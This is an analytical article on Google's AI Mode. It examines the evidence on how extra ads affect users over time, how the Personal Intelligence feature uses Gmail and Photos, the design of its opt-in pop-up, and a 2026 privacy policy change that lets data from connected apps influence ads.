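Google's researchers call a lasting fall in people's tendency to click ads "ads blindness" and a lasting rise "ads sightedness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they separated these learned changes in behavior from the immediate effect of a change to the ads.

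Suppose one group of users sees two ads per page for three months and another group sees four. By the end, the groups will click at different rates, but perhaps only because their pages differ. Google therefore follows the test with a period in which both groups see the same ads. If the four-ad group still clicks less, its members must have learned to click less during the test.

With this method, the researchers could measure users' learning only after the test ended. To track it during the test, they also showed the new version to a new random set of users each day. These users had spent nearly all their time with the old version, so if they clicked more than people who had been seeing the new version for weeks, the longer exposure had made people less willing to click.

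*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. Each time, people's willingness to click changed fastest at first and then settled at a new level. It rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing, measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to.

In response to these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to put more weight on whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They call the idea that more ads equal more money "misguided when taking the long view".

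That doesn't mean four ads are always too many. If ad quality drives what users learn, four good ads may do less harm than two bad ones. But the fourth ad came fourth in the auction, which can be because of a low bid or weak relevance. The researchers also found that changes to the page's design were much harder to model than changes to the ads. AI Mode is a new design, so Google probably can't work out the right number of ads from its old results.

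### Pandora and Facebook

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment, from June 2014 to April 2016, on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an American music service. Listeners got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, and each break had one ad, two ads, or one and two alternately. Pandora assigned 1% of its listeners to each of the nine combinations. Another 10% kept the usual four breaks an hour, with an average of 1.5 ads per break.

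The differences were smaller in practice, partly because Pandora changed the ads only in its mobile app and didn't always have a suitable ad to play. The groups averaged between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour. By the final month, each additional ad per hour had cut listening by 2.08%, give or take about 0.2 points. The group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than people on the usual schedule, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more.

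Most of this effect developed slowly. Early in the experiment, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the reduction was 0.07%, and it had taken 12 to 15 months to level off. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, in which the effect on listening also took more than a year to settle.

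Facebook users were similarly tolerant. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,810 Americans installed a desktop browser extension. The extension hid ads from one group, cutting the number they saw by 82%, but over six weeks that group spent only 6% more time on Facebook. The effect had not grown after nineteen weeks.

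For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but swapped in ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. This group's time on the site eventually fell by 13%. Making the ads less relevant changed people's behaviour more than removing four-fifths of them did, and this fits Google's finding about quality.

A much longer experiment points the same way on the number of ads. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year comparison using a group of users whom Facebook had kept free of ads as part of its own testing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say the result implies that 10% more ads would reduce time on Facebook by a little under 1%.

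### Can more search ads help users?

People go to Pandora for music and to Facebook mostly for other people's posts, so an ad is rarely what they came for. But someone searching for a plumber may be glad to see an ad for one.

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment on 3.3 million users of a large, unnamed American search engine. For 56 days in 2017, half the users saw the normal pages. For the other half, the search engine raised the score an ad needed to appear in the main column, and moved ads that fell short to the side. On their first search, people with normal pages saw an average of 1.00 ads in the main column, and the others saw 0.83.

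People who saw more ads made 2.47% more searches, but that figure depends heavily on a few extremely active users. Without the top 0.05% of users, it drops to 0.55%, and the median user's searches didn't change. This is fairly good evidence that the ads didn't drive people away, but weaker evidence that they attracted anyone.

Sahni and Zhang give two reasons to doubt that the extra searches came from people struggling to find things among the ads. The difference in searches persisted after both groups went back to the same pages, when the ads could no longer get in the way. It was also larger among people who had previously used the search engine to look for one of its competitors, and who would presumably have been quickest to leave if the results got worse.

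Their explanation is that search engines are slow to recognise good new websites, partly because they rely on links from other sites, which take time to build up. A new business can buy an ad in the meantime. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. Sahni doesn't think this applies to every ad, and told Kinni (2024) in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* that "the usual caveats about relying on one sample" apply.

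The experiment is also a better test of showing ads on more searches than of showing more ads per search. The share of pages with any ads in the main column was 31.0% in the low-ad group and 38.9% in the normal group. Pages that had any averaged about 2.7 ads in the low-ad group and 2.6 in the normal group. The results therefore support Google's plan to show ads on more AI Mode queries better than they support a fourth ad under the same answer.

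### What carries over to AI Mode

In the invented example from the discussion of Google's revenue, a thousand AI Mode searches earned $20 with two ads on each search that had any, and $22.80 with four, assuming people searched as much as before. The next table shows what would happen if they responded to ads as Pandora's listeners did. Doubling the ads would reduce searches by about 2% at first and 7% in the long run, although a doubling is slightly beyond the range that Pandora tested.

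| | Searches | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Two ads | 1,000 | $20.00 |
| Four ads, early on | 980 | $22.34 |
| Four ads, after a year or more | 930 | $21.20 |
| The same, if people also click 6% less because of ads blindness | 930 | $19.93 |

A one-month test would show a gain of about 12%, and Google might reasonably keep the fourth ad. A year later, half the gain would be gone, and a little ads blindness would be enough to remove the rest.

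The 7% is probably too pessimistic for ads below an answer, because people can scroll past a card, while an audio ad stops the music. Sahni and Zhang also found no loss of use. Ads inside the answer are harder to skip and could do more damage.

AI Mode also gives people fewer alternatives to the ads. The average page in Sahni and Zhang's experiment had about eleven unpaid results and four ads, while Patel's screenshot shows four ads with one written answer and three visible sources. With so little else to click, people may click weaker ads at first, be disappointed, and learn to ignore ads sooner. They may also think less of an answer because of a bad ad below it, which would matter more to Google than a lost click.

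On the other hand, the shortage of links could make a good ad more useful. SE Ranking found that AI Mode seldom cites the companies that advertise with its answers, so the ads do introduce additional companies. Sahni and Zhang's explanation also depends on those companies being worth finding, which nobody has tested for AI Mode.

People who ask follow-up questions can see ads repeatedly. Schwartz saw eight ads over two turns in the conversation about phones. Pandora's listeners responded mainly to the total number of ads per hour, with only a slight preference for shorter, more frequent breaks. If AI Mode users are similar, two ads under each of two answers will bother them about as much as four under one. It would then be better for Google to limit the ads in a whole conversation than the ads in each block.

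Little of this will have shown up yet, because Google only announced ads on follow-up questions in late October 2026. If people adjust as slowly as Pandora's listeners did, the full effect won't be visible until late 2027 or early 2028.

### Clicks and reactions so far

There appears to be no published click rate for AI Mode ads. Google has begun to tell website owners how often people click their unpaid links in its AI features, and the early figures differ. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a check of ten sites in which the combined click rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate in web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) found site owners reporting rates that were worse than normal search, about the same, or better. Schwartz thinks the rate depends on the query and the content.

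These figures can't be used to judge how people respond to ads, because a person who has read a full answer about pool chemicals may have no reason to open the page it came from but still needs to buy the chemicals. In February, Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) reported figures for ordinary results pages from Aleyda Solis, a search consultant. Unpaid links' share of clicks fell in every industry covered, while ads took a larger share for some shopping searches. The same could be happening in AI Mode, where ads also appear beside a generated answer.

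There is also little evidence on what users think. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reported on a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found that people disliked Google's AI search. The complaint was about AI search generally, not its ads. People keep using AI Mode more, and their sessions have been getting longer, which rules out a mass departure. But growth this fast could easily hide a loss of 5% or 10% caused by ads.

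### How easily people could leave

The nearest alternative to AI Mode is ordinary Google search. Google says it earns more from an ordinary search than from one in AI Mode, so a user who switches back to avoid the ads may make Google more money. The risk for Google is that users will leave for another company.

Many would presumably try ChatGPT, but it has ads too. Adthena's *AI Search Ads* says that ChatGPT shows ads on more than four times the share of US queries that AI Mode does. But SE Ranking found ads on slightly fewer commercial prompts in ChatGPT than in AI Mode.

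Both findings can be right. Four times the 5.8% that Adthena found for AI Mode in the second quarter is about 23%, close to SE Ranking's 26% for ChatGPT. So ChatGPT seems to show ads on roughly a quarter of questions in both datasets, while AI Mode's rate depends much more on whether the question is commercial. Someone who switches may see more ads or fewer, depending on what they ask.

OpenAI has been making it easier to advertise on ChatGPT. According to Adthena, OpenAI scrapped a $200,000 minimum spend, and clicks now cost $3 to $5 across seven markets. Fletcher (2026), in *Google AI Overviews & ChatGPT Ads*, wrote in May that the ads had been "rough" for the first companies to try them. More advertisers might improve the match between ads and questions, which was poor when SE Ranking tested it in July. If the match stays poor, Google's research suggests that ChatGPT's users will learn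 to ignore the ads.

People don't seem to switch services over ads very often. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little movement between Facebook and competing sites when they changed the ads. But people who leave Facebook also leave their friends behind, while a question works just as well in another chatbot, so AI Mode is easier to leave. People still have little reason to switch to an assistant with about as many ads. An assistant without ads would be a stronger competitor.

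### How to tell whether four is too many

Google could find out how more ads affect users over time by randomly assigning people a maximum of two, three or four ads per answer and keeping those limits for at least a year. It could then show everyone the same number of ads for a few weeks to see whether people who had been shown more ads had become more likely to ignore them, an effect called ads blindness.

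The groups wouldn't need to be large by Google's standards. Pandora's groups had about 1.8 million listeners each, enough to measure a group's average listening to within about half a percent. That many people would be less than 0.2% of AI Mode's billion monthly users.

Outsiders can't learn how more ads affect users over time by comparing people who see four ads with people who see two, because the first group is probably asking about more expensive things. Goli and colleagues tried several methods of this kind on Pandora's data, and some got the direction of an effect wrong.

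A test of more ads should record how many days each person comes back and how much revenue each brings in across AI Mode and ordinary search together. The number of queries would be a bad measure of success because it also rises when people struggle to find what they want. The per-person averages must include people who stop coming, or the group with more ads will look better simply because it has lost the users who disliked them.

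Four ads are too many for Google if the four-ad group brings in less revenue per person than the two-ad group once the figures stabilize. They are too many for users if the four-ad group comes back less often, even if Google earns more from it. Four ads could therefore be too many for users but not for Google, as in the third row of the table, where Google earns 6% more from people who search 7% less.

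## What Personal Intelligence does and how the pop-up asks for it

Someone who asks AI Mode to plan a family weekend gets a fairly generic answer unless they type out their dates, their hotel and what the children like. Personal Intelligence lets AI Mode look up these details in the person's email, photos and other Google data. The pop-up, which Patel found in the same week as the four ads, asks people to allow this.

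### From a hotel booking to an itinerary

Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, the post that introduced the feature to AI Mode in January 2026, gives the example of a family looking for things to do and places to eat on a trip. AI Mode finds their hotel booking in Gmail and pictures of earlier holidays in Google Photos. It suggests an interactive museum for the children, and an old-fashioned ice cream parlour because the family's photos include a lot of ice cream selfies.

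*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google white paper, explains what happens in between. It came out shortly before the feature reached AI Mode and is mostly about the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. But its diagram shows Search using the same underlying engine, so the steps are probably much the same in AI Mode.

The system first checks whether a question needs personal information. It gives general questions a quick, ordinary answer, but more personal ones take longer, and the user may see the word "Personalizing" while the model works.

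Next, the model searches for relevant items. AI Mode already splits a question into several web searches, and it can now search the user's Gmail and Photos in the same way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google brings its Personal Intelligence personalization technology to AI Mode* (2026). For a question about restaurants near a hotel, the model looks for the trip in recent emails and for past restaurant reservations that suggest what the user likes. It relies partly on dense retrieval, which compares the meaning of texts rather than their exact words, so a search for a hotel booking can find an email that says only "Your stay is confirmed".

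The model can't read the whole inbox at once. Gemini 3, the model behind the feature at launch, could take in a million tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), or very roughly 750,000 English words. Someone with 40,000 emails averaging 200 words has eight million words in Gmail alone, more than ten times that limit. So the system picks out the pieces that seem useful, condenses them and adds only those to the request, a process Google calls "context packing". For the family's trip, these might be the hotel's address, the dates and a note that they like ice cream.

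Finally, the model combines the personal details with what it found on the web and writes the answer. If it chose the wrong details, the answer will be wrong for that person even if every web page it used was accurate.

By late November 2026, AI Mode could read Gmail, Calendar, Photos and Wallet if the user had connected them. Schwartz notes that people can also use Personal Intelligence without connecting any of these. AI Mode then relies on their earlier searches and other saved activity.

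Connecting an app also lets Google use its data outside AI Mode. According to Google's help page, the permission covers all of the company's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Someone who connects Gmail to get a better itinerary therefore also gives Google's shopping service permission to use their Gmail data.

Google's examples focus heavily on shopping. In one, a person needs a coat for a trip, and AI Mode gets the destination and month (Chicago in March) from a flight confirmation and the preferred brands from past purchases. Robby Stein, the vice president of product for Google Search, also describes looking for sneakers. AI Mode used a brand Stein had just bought to suggest another style, and Stein bought a pair "instantly".

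### Socks, golf and a returned book

Google is fairly open about the mistakes Personal Intelligence makes. Venkatachary calls it "tunnel vision" when the model relies too heavily on something true about the user. For example, a person who likes coffee shops asks for an itinerary for Australia and gets one built around coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy and is offered only running socks.

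Other mistakes come from false inferences. The model might find a receipt for heavy metal tickets and recommend more concerts, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It might recommend the sequel to a book that the person returned the next day. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course but doesn't love golf and goes there only because of their son.

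Receipts and photos show what somebody did but often not why, so Personal Intelligence can misread them, even with more emails to draw on. Most of these errors would only be a nuisance in a travel plan, but some could be painful. For example, it might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner because the model can miss a divorce or a death.

Users can correct the model in a follow-up message, but it may not retain the correction. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later the model recommends a steakhouse. Google also says it aims to keep the model from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health, though the model will discuss them if asked.

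The white paper contains no error rates, and Google has since moved AI Mode to newer models. The examples are more useful for knowing what kinds of mistakes to expect than how often to expect them.

### What Google trains on

Google's announcements make the training sound narrower than its help page does. In its January post about AI Mode and in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026), Google says it trains its models on "limited info", such as people's prompts and the model's responses, and not directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or Photos library.

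The help page repeats that Google doesn't train directly on the inbox, but says it does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search takes from people's emails and photos to answer their questions. The "summary" may be the whole email if the email is short or especially relevant, and a hotel confirmation could easily be both.

These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because "such as" doesn't imply a complete list. Even prompts and responses can contain private details. For example, an answer about restaurants near the family's hotel may name the hotel. But someone who had read only the announcements would probably be surprised that Google might use an entire email.

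Google filters or obscures personal data in conversations before training on them. Woodward gives the example of a family minivan whose licence plate number Gemini found in a photo. Google doesn't train on the photo, and it wants the model to learn that it can find a plate number when someone asks, without learning the number itself. Outsiders can't check how well the filtering works.

Human reviewers also see some of the data, after Google has disconnected it from the person's account and reduced the personal information in it. They don't normally look at the photos themselves. The help page advises people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Taken literally, that advice would rule out connecting email for almost anyone who receives bank statements or medical letters there.

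The help page still limits the feature to paying US subscribers, so its text probably predates 17 March, when Google dropped that limit. The terms seem to have changed little since then. Chen (2026) found similar statements about training and human review in Google's help pages on 23 November. The site that published Chen's article, *AI Mode Personal Intelligence*, labels it "AI-assisted".

### Who can use it, and where

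Google released the feature first in the Gemini app and then in AI Mode, starting each time with paying subscribers in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Product | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Gemini app | Launch for paying US subscribers |
| 22 January | AI Mode | Launch for paying US subscribers, in English, with Gmail and Photos |
| 17 March | AI Mode | Opened to US users without a subscription |
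| April | Gemini app | Extended to paying subscribers in many other countries |
| 6 May | AI Mode | Extended to paying subscribers outside the US |
| Later in May | AI Mode | Opened to non-subscribers in nearly 200 countries and territories |
| 23 November | AI Mode | Wallet added, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow |

In the March expansion, Google also began offering the feature to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome. Jetstream's *AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Goes Global* (2026) reports the 6 May step. About two weeks later, Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) put the number of supported languages at 98.

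The "nearly 200" countries do not include all of Europe. Android Authority reported that the April expansion of the Gemini app left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In late November, Germany was still missing from the list of countries where AI Mode's connections are available, according to *Google verknüpft AI Mode mit Wallet und Drive* (Seyfferth, 2026). The rest of the European Union may well be missing too, but Germany's absence alone doesn't prove it.

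Users must be at least 18 and signed in to a personal Google account, not a work or school one. According to Chen, they also need to have their search history and personalised recommendations turned on. For Gmail, they need another setting turned on that lets Google's other products use the content of their email.

*A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced the November additions. With Wallet connected, AI Mode can suggest ways to cut everyday spending or work out which credit card earns the most on a purchase. It can read information from the accounts but can't move or invest money, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). Google expected to add connections to Drive and the Gemini app within weeks. Drive would let AI Mode use documents and spreadsheets, for example to draw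 up a plan for preparing a tax return. The Gemini connection would let people carry an idea between AI Mode and the Gemini app.

Google also promised a "Personalization" icon that will show which personal context AI Mode used in an answer. This should make mistakes much easier to catch. A user who gets an itinerary full of vegetarian restaurants could see that AI Mode had relied on an old preference and tell it they now eat meat. But the icon was still due "soon" ten months after Personal Intelligence launched in AI Mode.

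### The pop-up

The pop-up's heading is "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence". Below it, Google invites people to make Search "uniquely yours" by connecting more of their Google apps, "all while safeguarding your info", and tells them, "You're in control and can change this anytime." A blue button leads to the settings.

The pop-up asks users to opt in and turns nothing on by itself. Connected apps are off by default, users choose which ones to connect, and people who connect none can keep using AI Mode. The phrase "more of your Google apps" suggests that Google may also be showing the pop-up to people who have already connected one.

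Schwartz doesn't say whether the pop-up has an equally plain way to decline. Google says the Gemini app first shows a card with a "Get started" button, then a choice between "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". If AI Mode's settings work similarly, a person who presses the blue button can still decline on the next screen, though a "No thanks" button beside the blue one would be more convenient.

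The text that Schwartz quotes doesn't mention ads, training or human reviewers. Yet data from connected apps can now shape the ads in AI Mode, under a privacy policy change that Osmundson (2026) covered ten days earlier in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*. Google may explain all of this after people press the button, but by then they have already taken a step towards accepting.

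Schwartz called the pop-up "a bit extreme" but noted that Google had done similar things before. Schwartz gave no examples, but one might be the phone notifications described in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sending Push Notifications That Go To AI Mode Searches* (2025). Each notification was about a topic in the news, and tapping it opened an AI Mode search that Google had already written. Glenn Gabe, who had been getting them, suspected that Google would count each tap as a new query.

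Google's best defence of the pop-up is that people can't choose a feature they have never heard of. To find it without a prompt, a user has to open Search, tap their profile, go to the personalisation settings and look for connected apps, and few people would do that out of curiosity. Google said in January that subscribers should see an "invitation" to try the feature in AI Mode, so the November pop-up continues a practice it announced at the start. Woodward also calls connecting apps to Gemini "a top user request", though Google has published no figures on how many people asked for it.

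This is a good argument for showing a pop-up, but it doesn't justify leaving out the main drawbacks. If the purpose is to let people choose, they need to know those as well as the benefits. Google could have covered them by adding one sentence about ads and training.

### How much the design of a prompt matters

Most of the relevant experiments are about cookie banners, the notices on websites that ask visitors to accept tracking. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) tested several designs on 40 people during their everyday browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the banner's first page, leaving only "accept all", raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the notice blocked the page or appeared at its edge made no detectable difference.

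If those results apply here, whether the prompt has a decline button matters more than Google's choice of a pop-up, which Schwartz found extreme. The sample of forty people is small, but each person saw several designs, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate groups.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and Fahl, 2019) studied a far larger sample, more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. It found that nudging, such as highlighting the accept button in blue, as Google does, had a large effect on what people chose. More people also accepted tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow it for each category or company separately.

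That last result should work against Google, because AI Mode users connect each app separately. The blue button may persuade more people to start, only for some of them to stop or connect just one app when they see the list. A "Connect all" button like the one in the Gemini app would largely solve this problem.

The design of a consent request doesn't always affect what people choose. In the first of two experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most of the 228 participants agreed to every request, whether or not the design pushed them to. In the second, with 255 participants, the researchers reversed the nudges to favour privacy. Preselecting the private option worked, and so did making the other option harder to reach. Pushing people to agree changes few decisions when nearly everyone already does, but a design that favours privacy can still change many.

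Habit probably explains some of this. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning from an earlier survey that people in such experiments are used to pressing "accept", because so many banners give them no real choice. Habit should matter less for Google's pop-up, because a person who presses the blue button without reading still has to pick an app on the next screen. Google also offers something useful in return, which cookie banners seldom do, so many people may accept because they want better answers.

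The acceptance rates for cookie banners therefore can't be used to predict how many people will connect their apps. But even a small effect would matter to Google. AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users, and if all of them saw the pop-up, each percentage point of acceptance would mean at least ten million more people connecting their apps. Google has good reason to test several versions, and Patel may have seen only one of them.

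## How data from connected apps can affect ads

Until 16 October 2026, Google's *Privacy Policy* ruled out personalized ads based on what people keep in Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new version makes an exception for people who share data from those apps with another Google service that supports personalized ads. Search is one such service, so the exception covers anyone who lets AI Mode access their email or photos.

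Google used to scan messages in free Gmail accounts to choose ads. It stopped in 2017, after lawsuits and years of criticism, and has since targeted Gmail's ads with other data, such as people's searches and YouTube activity. According to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026), the new wording appears to be the first since then to let inbox content influence ads, even indirectly.

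### What changed in the policy

Google kept the old sentence and added a clause at the end that begins "unless you choose to make data from these services available". Ghedin (2026) prints the two versions one after the other in *Blink and you missed it*.

Most coverage focused on that clause, but anoni.net's *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) describes two more changes. Google added a sentence under which Search may process some of the data people let it access "to personalize content, including ads". It also expanded its description of what ads can be based on, adding "personalized content from Google services" to people's "interests and activity". An AI Mode answer based on someone's hotel booking would seem to be that kind of content.

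Other Google pages have made the promise more simply. Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* stated in May, and still stated in August, that the company doesn't use data from Drive, Gmail and Photos for ads, with no conditions. In November, Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* still began by saying that personal data in Photos is "never used for ads". The exception came much further down the page and was wider than the one in the privacy policy, because it included third-party services that support ads.

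Neither the old promise nor the new clause mentions Wallet, which AI Mode has been able to read since late November. The policy's sentence about Gmail therefore does not establish whether Google may use Wallet data for ads.

### From a flight confirmation to an ad

Suppose someone has connected Gmail to Search and has an email confirming a flight to Oslo in January, on a fare that allows only a cabin bag. They ask AI Mode, "What suitcase should I get for my trip?"

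| Step | In the example | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The user connects an app | Search can now read Gmail | Google documents this |
| AI Mode uses an item from the app | It finds the flight and recommends cabin bags | Google describes a similar case, with a coat |
| Google matches ads to the answer | Ads for cabin bags appear | Google documents the matching, but the effect of the email is inferred |
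| Google saves the interaction | The record includes an answer that mentions Oslo in January | Google documents this |
| The record informs later ads | A search for gloves a week later brings up ads for very warm ones | Google allows for this, but the example is inferred |

The email could therefore affect ads in two ways, the quicker of which is through the answer. Because Google matches ads to the response as well as the question, an email that leads AI Mode to write about cabin bags will probably bring up ads for them too, though the luggage company never sees the email. Digital Trends, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026), also described the inbox influencing ads by shaping the answer.

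The person would probably have got much the same ads by typing "cabin bag for a January trip to Oslo", but they would have chosen to mention Oslo. Once they have connected Gmail, AI Mode selects which details to use, and the person may not know which email those details came from.

The slower route is Search Services History, Google's record of a person's activity in Search and related services. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, Google uses this record to help personalize recommendations and ads, depending on the person's settings. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, written before the policy change, pointed out that the record includes AI Mode's responses, which can now contain details from Gmail. Google had therefore documented most of this route while its privacy policy still ruled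 out ads based on Gmail content.

Google's help page on connected apps is now more explicit. According to anoni.net, it says Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from people's email and photos, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads".

Google also says that ads will not be based "directly" on anyone's inbox or photo library. The word "directly" limits this assurance. The summaries that Google uses for training can amount to a whole email if it is short, as flight confirmations often are. If the same summaries can inform ads, nearly all of an email could influence ads without Google having used the inbox "directly". But this reading combines two separate answers on the help page, and Google hasn't confirmed it.

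Researchers could test the first route by creating two accounts with the same search history and giving only one of them the flight email and a connection to Gmail. If they asked the suitcase question several hundred times from each account, a consistent difference in the ads would show that the email affected them. They could test the second route by searching for gloves in ordinary search a week later. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the evidence so far covers what Google allows itself to do but not how often it does it.

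### What the exception leaves out

*Google makes a privacy policy exception* (Sood, 2026), the first report of the change, stresses that the exception concerns information people choose to share with eligible services. The exception doesn't apply to people who have connected nothing to Search, and it doesn't mean that Google has gone back to scanning every inbox for ads. Google says that it doesn't give advertisers access to a person's inbox or photo library, or tell them the person's name or email address without permission.

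A photo can still affect the ads of someone who has connected no apps. If they search with a picture using Google Lens, the results may become part of their search history, which Google may use for ads. But they have to choose that picture themselves, whereas connecting Photos lets Search look through their library.

Google doesn't personalize ads using sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation. This should prevent the most alarming cases, but it may not stop an ordinary ad that is based on sensitive information. For example, AI Mode might infer a trip to Prague from an email about treatment at a clinic there. A hotel ad based on that inference would be a travel ad, and Google has not explained whether its rule would exclude it.

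### When connected users started to see ads

When Google opened Personal Intelligence to everyone in the United States in March 2026, it told Search Engine Land that people who had connected their apps to AI Mode saw no ads there. Google said this was not changing "right now", but that it expected ads to work in a similar way for these users later. The headline of Mean CEO's article on that report, *Google says AI Mode stays ad-free for Personal Intelligence users* (2026), makes Google's statement sound like more of a commitment than it was.

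When Fast Company Middle East asked Google about this after June, spokesperson Allie Bodack referred to the statement to Search Engine Land. Asked whether Google was using Personal Intelligence to target ads elsewhere, such as in ordinary search, Bodack replied, "that's not the case today".

By 25 October, Google had started testing ads in AI Mode for people with Personal Intelligence turned on, according to TechSpot. The ad-free period therefore ended between the summer and late October. Google doesn't seem to have announced a date, and because it called this a test, some connected users may still have seen no ads.

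Google had said that it didn't show ads to users who connected their apps, and that it didn't use their data to choose ads. In the test, it began showing ads to connected users. The new policy also allows Google to use their data to choose ads, but doesn't establish that it does so. A connected user who sees a luggage ad in AI Mode may be seeing it only because they asked about luggage.

Google also has more to gain from the pop-up than it would have had in March. When connected users saw no ads, each person who connected an app shrank the audience for ads in AI Mode. That conflict had at least begun to disappear by early November, when Patel found the pop-up. This is weak evidence about Google's motives, because Google had been promoting the feature since January and had already used pop-ups in the Gemini app.

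### What users can turn off

Four settings affect whether a person's email and photos can influence their ads, and none of them does everything.

| Action | What it stops | What remains | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Workspace and Photos from Search | New access to email and photos | Data already saved from them, which Google can still use for ads | AI Mode answers based on email and photos |
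| Delete Search Services History | Use of the deleted records | New records, if the apps are still connected | Easy access to past searches |
| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | Results based on personal activity | Location, age and previous searches | Personalized results in Search, Maps, Shopping and other services |
| Turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center | Personalized ads | AI Mode's use of connected apps | Ads chosen to suit the user's interests |

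Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, explains how to reach the first setting. From any Google site, a person opens their account and goes to "Data & privacy", then "Personalization settings", then the personalized recommendations for Search services. "Connected Content Apps" is under the heading "Additional Personal Intelligence". Ghedin, a technology writer, couldn't find the screen.

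When a person disconnects the apps, Google warns them that it can still use data it has already collected, including for ads. In the Oslo example, even if the person disconnected Gmail and deleted the flight confirmation, Search Services History would still contain an answer about their trip. They would have to delete that history too. It makes sense to disconnect first, because otherwise the next question about the trip could create a new record.

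Someone who likes the personalized answers but doesn't want their email to affect ads can turn off ad personalization, but this may only partly work. It probably prevents email from influencing ads through Search Services History. But Google also chooses ads to fit what AI Mode has just written, so someone who gets a recommendation for cabin bags because of an email could still get ads for cabin bags, unless Google treats those as personalized too. TechSpot notes that turning off ad personalization doesn't necessarily stop connected apps from supplying data to the AI features.

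People lose less than they might expect by disconnecting apps from Search, because the Gemini app has its own connections. For instance, someone who disconnects Gmail from Search can still ask the Gemini app to find their car's tyre size in an old email, which is Shah's example of what Personal Intelligence can do. Shah reports that Google doesn't use data from the Gemini app's connections for ads. The privacy policy is consistent with this, since it mentions access by both Search and Gemini but refers to ads only in connection with Search.

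Ars Technica, quoted by Slashdot, says the easiest way to keep personal data out of ads is to disconnect the apps in Gemini's settings. If Shah is right, people would also need to disconnect them from Search. The separation may also become less clear once Google connects AI Mode to the Gemini app as planned, because what a person discusses in Gemini could then become part of an AI Mode conversation.

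### A broken promise or a user's choice?

Critics argue Google has gone back on its word. Shah calls the change a loophole in one of Google's oldest privacy promises and says the ad clause "isn't something most people would've agreed to" if Google had asked. Ghedin thinks anything users share with AI Mode is now "fair game" for ads, and suspects Google made the wording vague on purpose.

Google replied in a statement to Ars Technica that connecting apps is entirely opt-in. It added that ads will continue to reflect things like the question, the context of the response and the person's interests.

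The criticism is strongest for people who connected Gmail between January and mid-October, when the policy still ruled out ads based on Gmail content. Google later changed what that connection allows, and the warning it shows when people disconnect suggests that it can still use data from before they disconnected. For people who connected their apps after 16 October, the exception was already in the policy, even if few of them had read it. Google has kept its promise to people who never connected their apps.

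Google's reply also depends on what people think they are choosing. The pop-up appeared three weeks after the new policy took effect, so Google could have mentioned ads in it, but in the text Schwartz quotes, Google promises only better search, safeguards and control. A person who accepts on that basis has clearly agreed to let AI Mode use their email to answer questions, while it is much harder to argue that they have agreed to let their email influence their ads, unless Google explains this on the next screen.

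Google deserves some credit for putting the exception in writing, which makes the policy more accurate. Before October, people had to piece together the possible connection to ads from several support pages. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Fast Company Middle East that it was "unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company" to find out how this worked. Google still seems to have done little to draw attention to the change, since TechSpot credits Android Authority with spotting it a week after it took effect.

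### Consent and combining data

European Union law would make this arrangement difficult to offer in its present form. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company designated as a gatekeeper cannot combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services unless it gives the user a specific choice and the user consents. The European Commission designated Google's parent company as a gatekeeper in 2023 and listed Search among its main services. It didn't list Gmail, but the rule also covers combining data with unlisted services.

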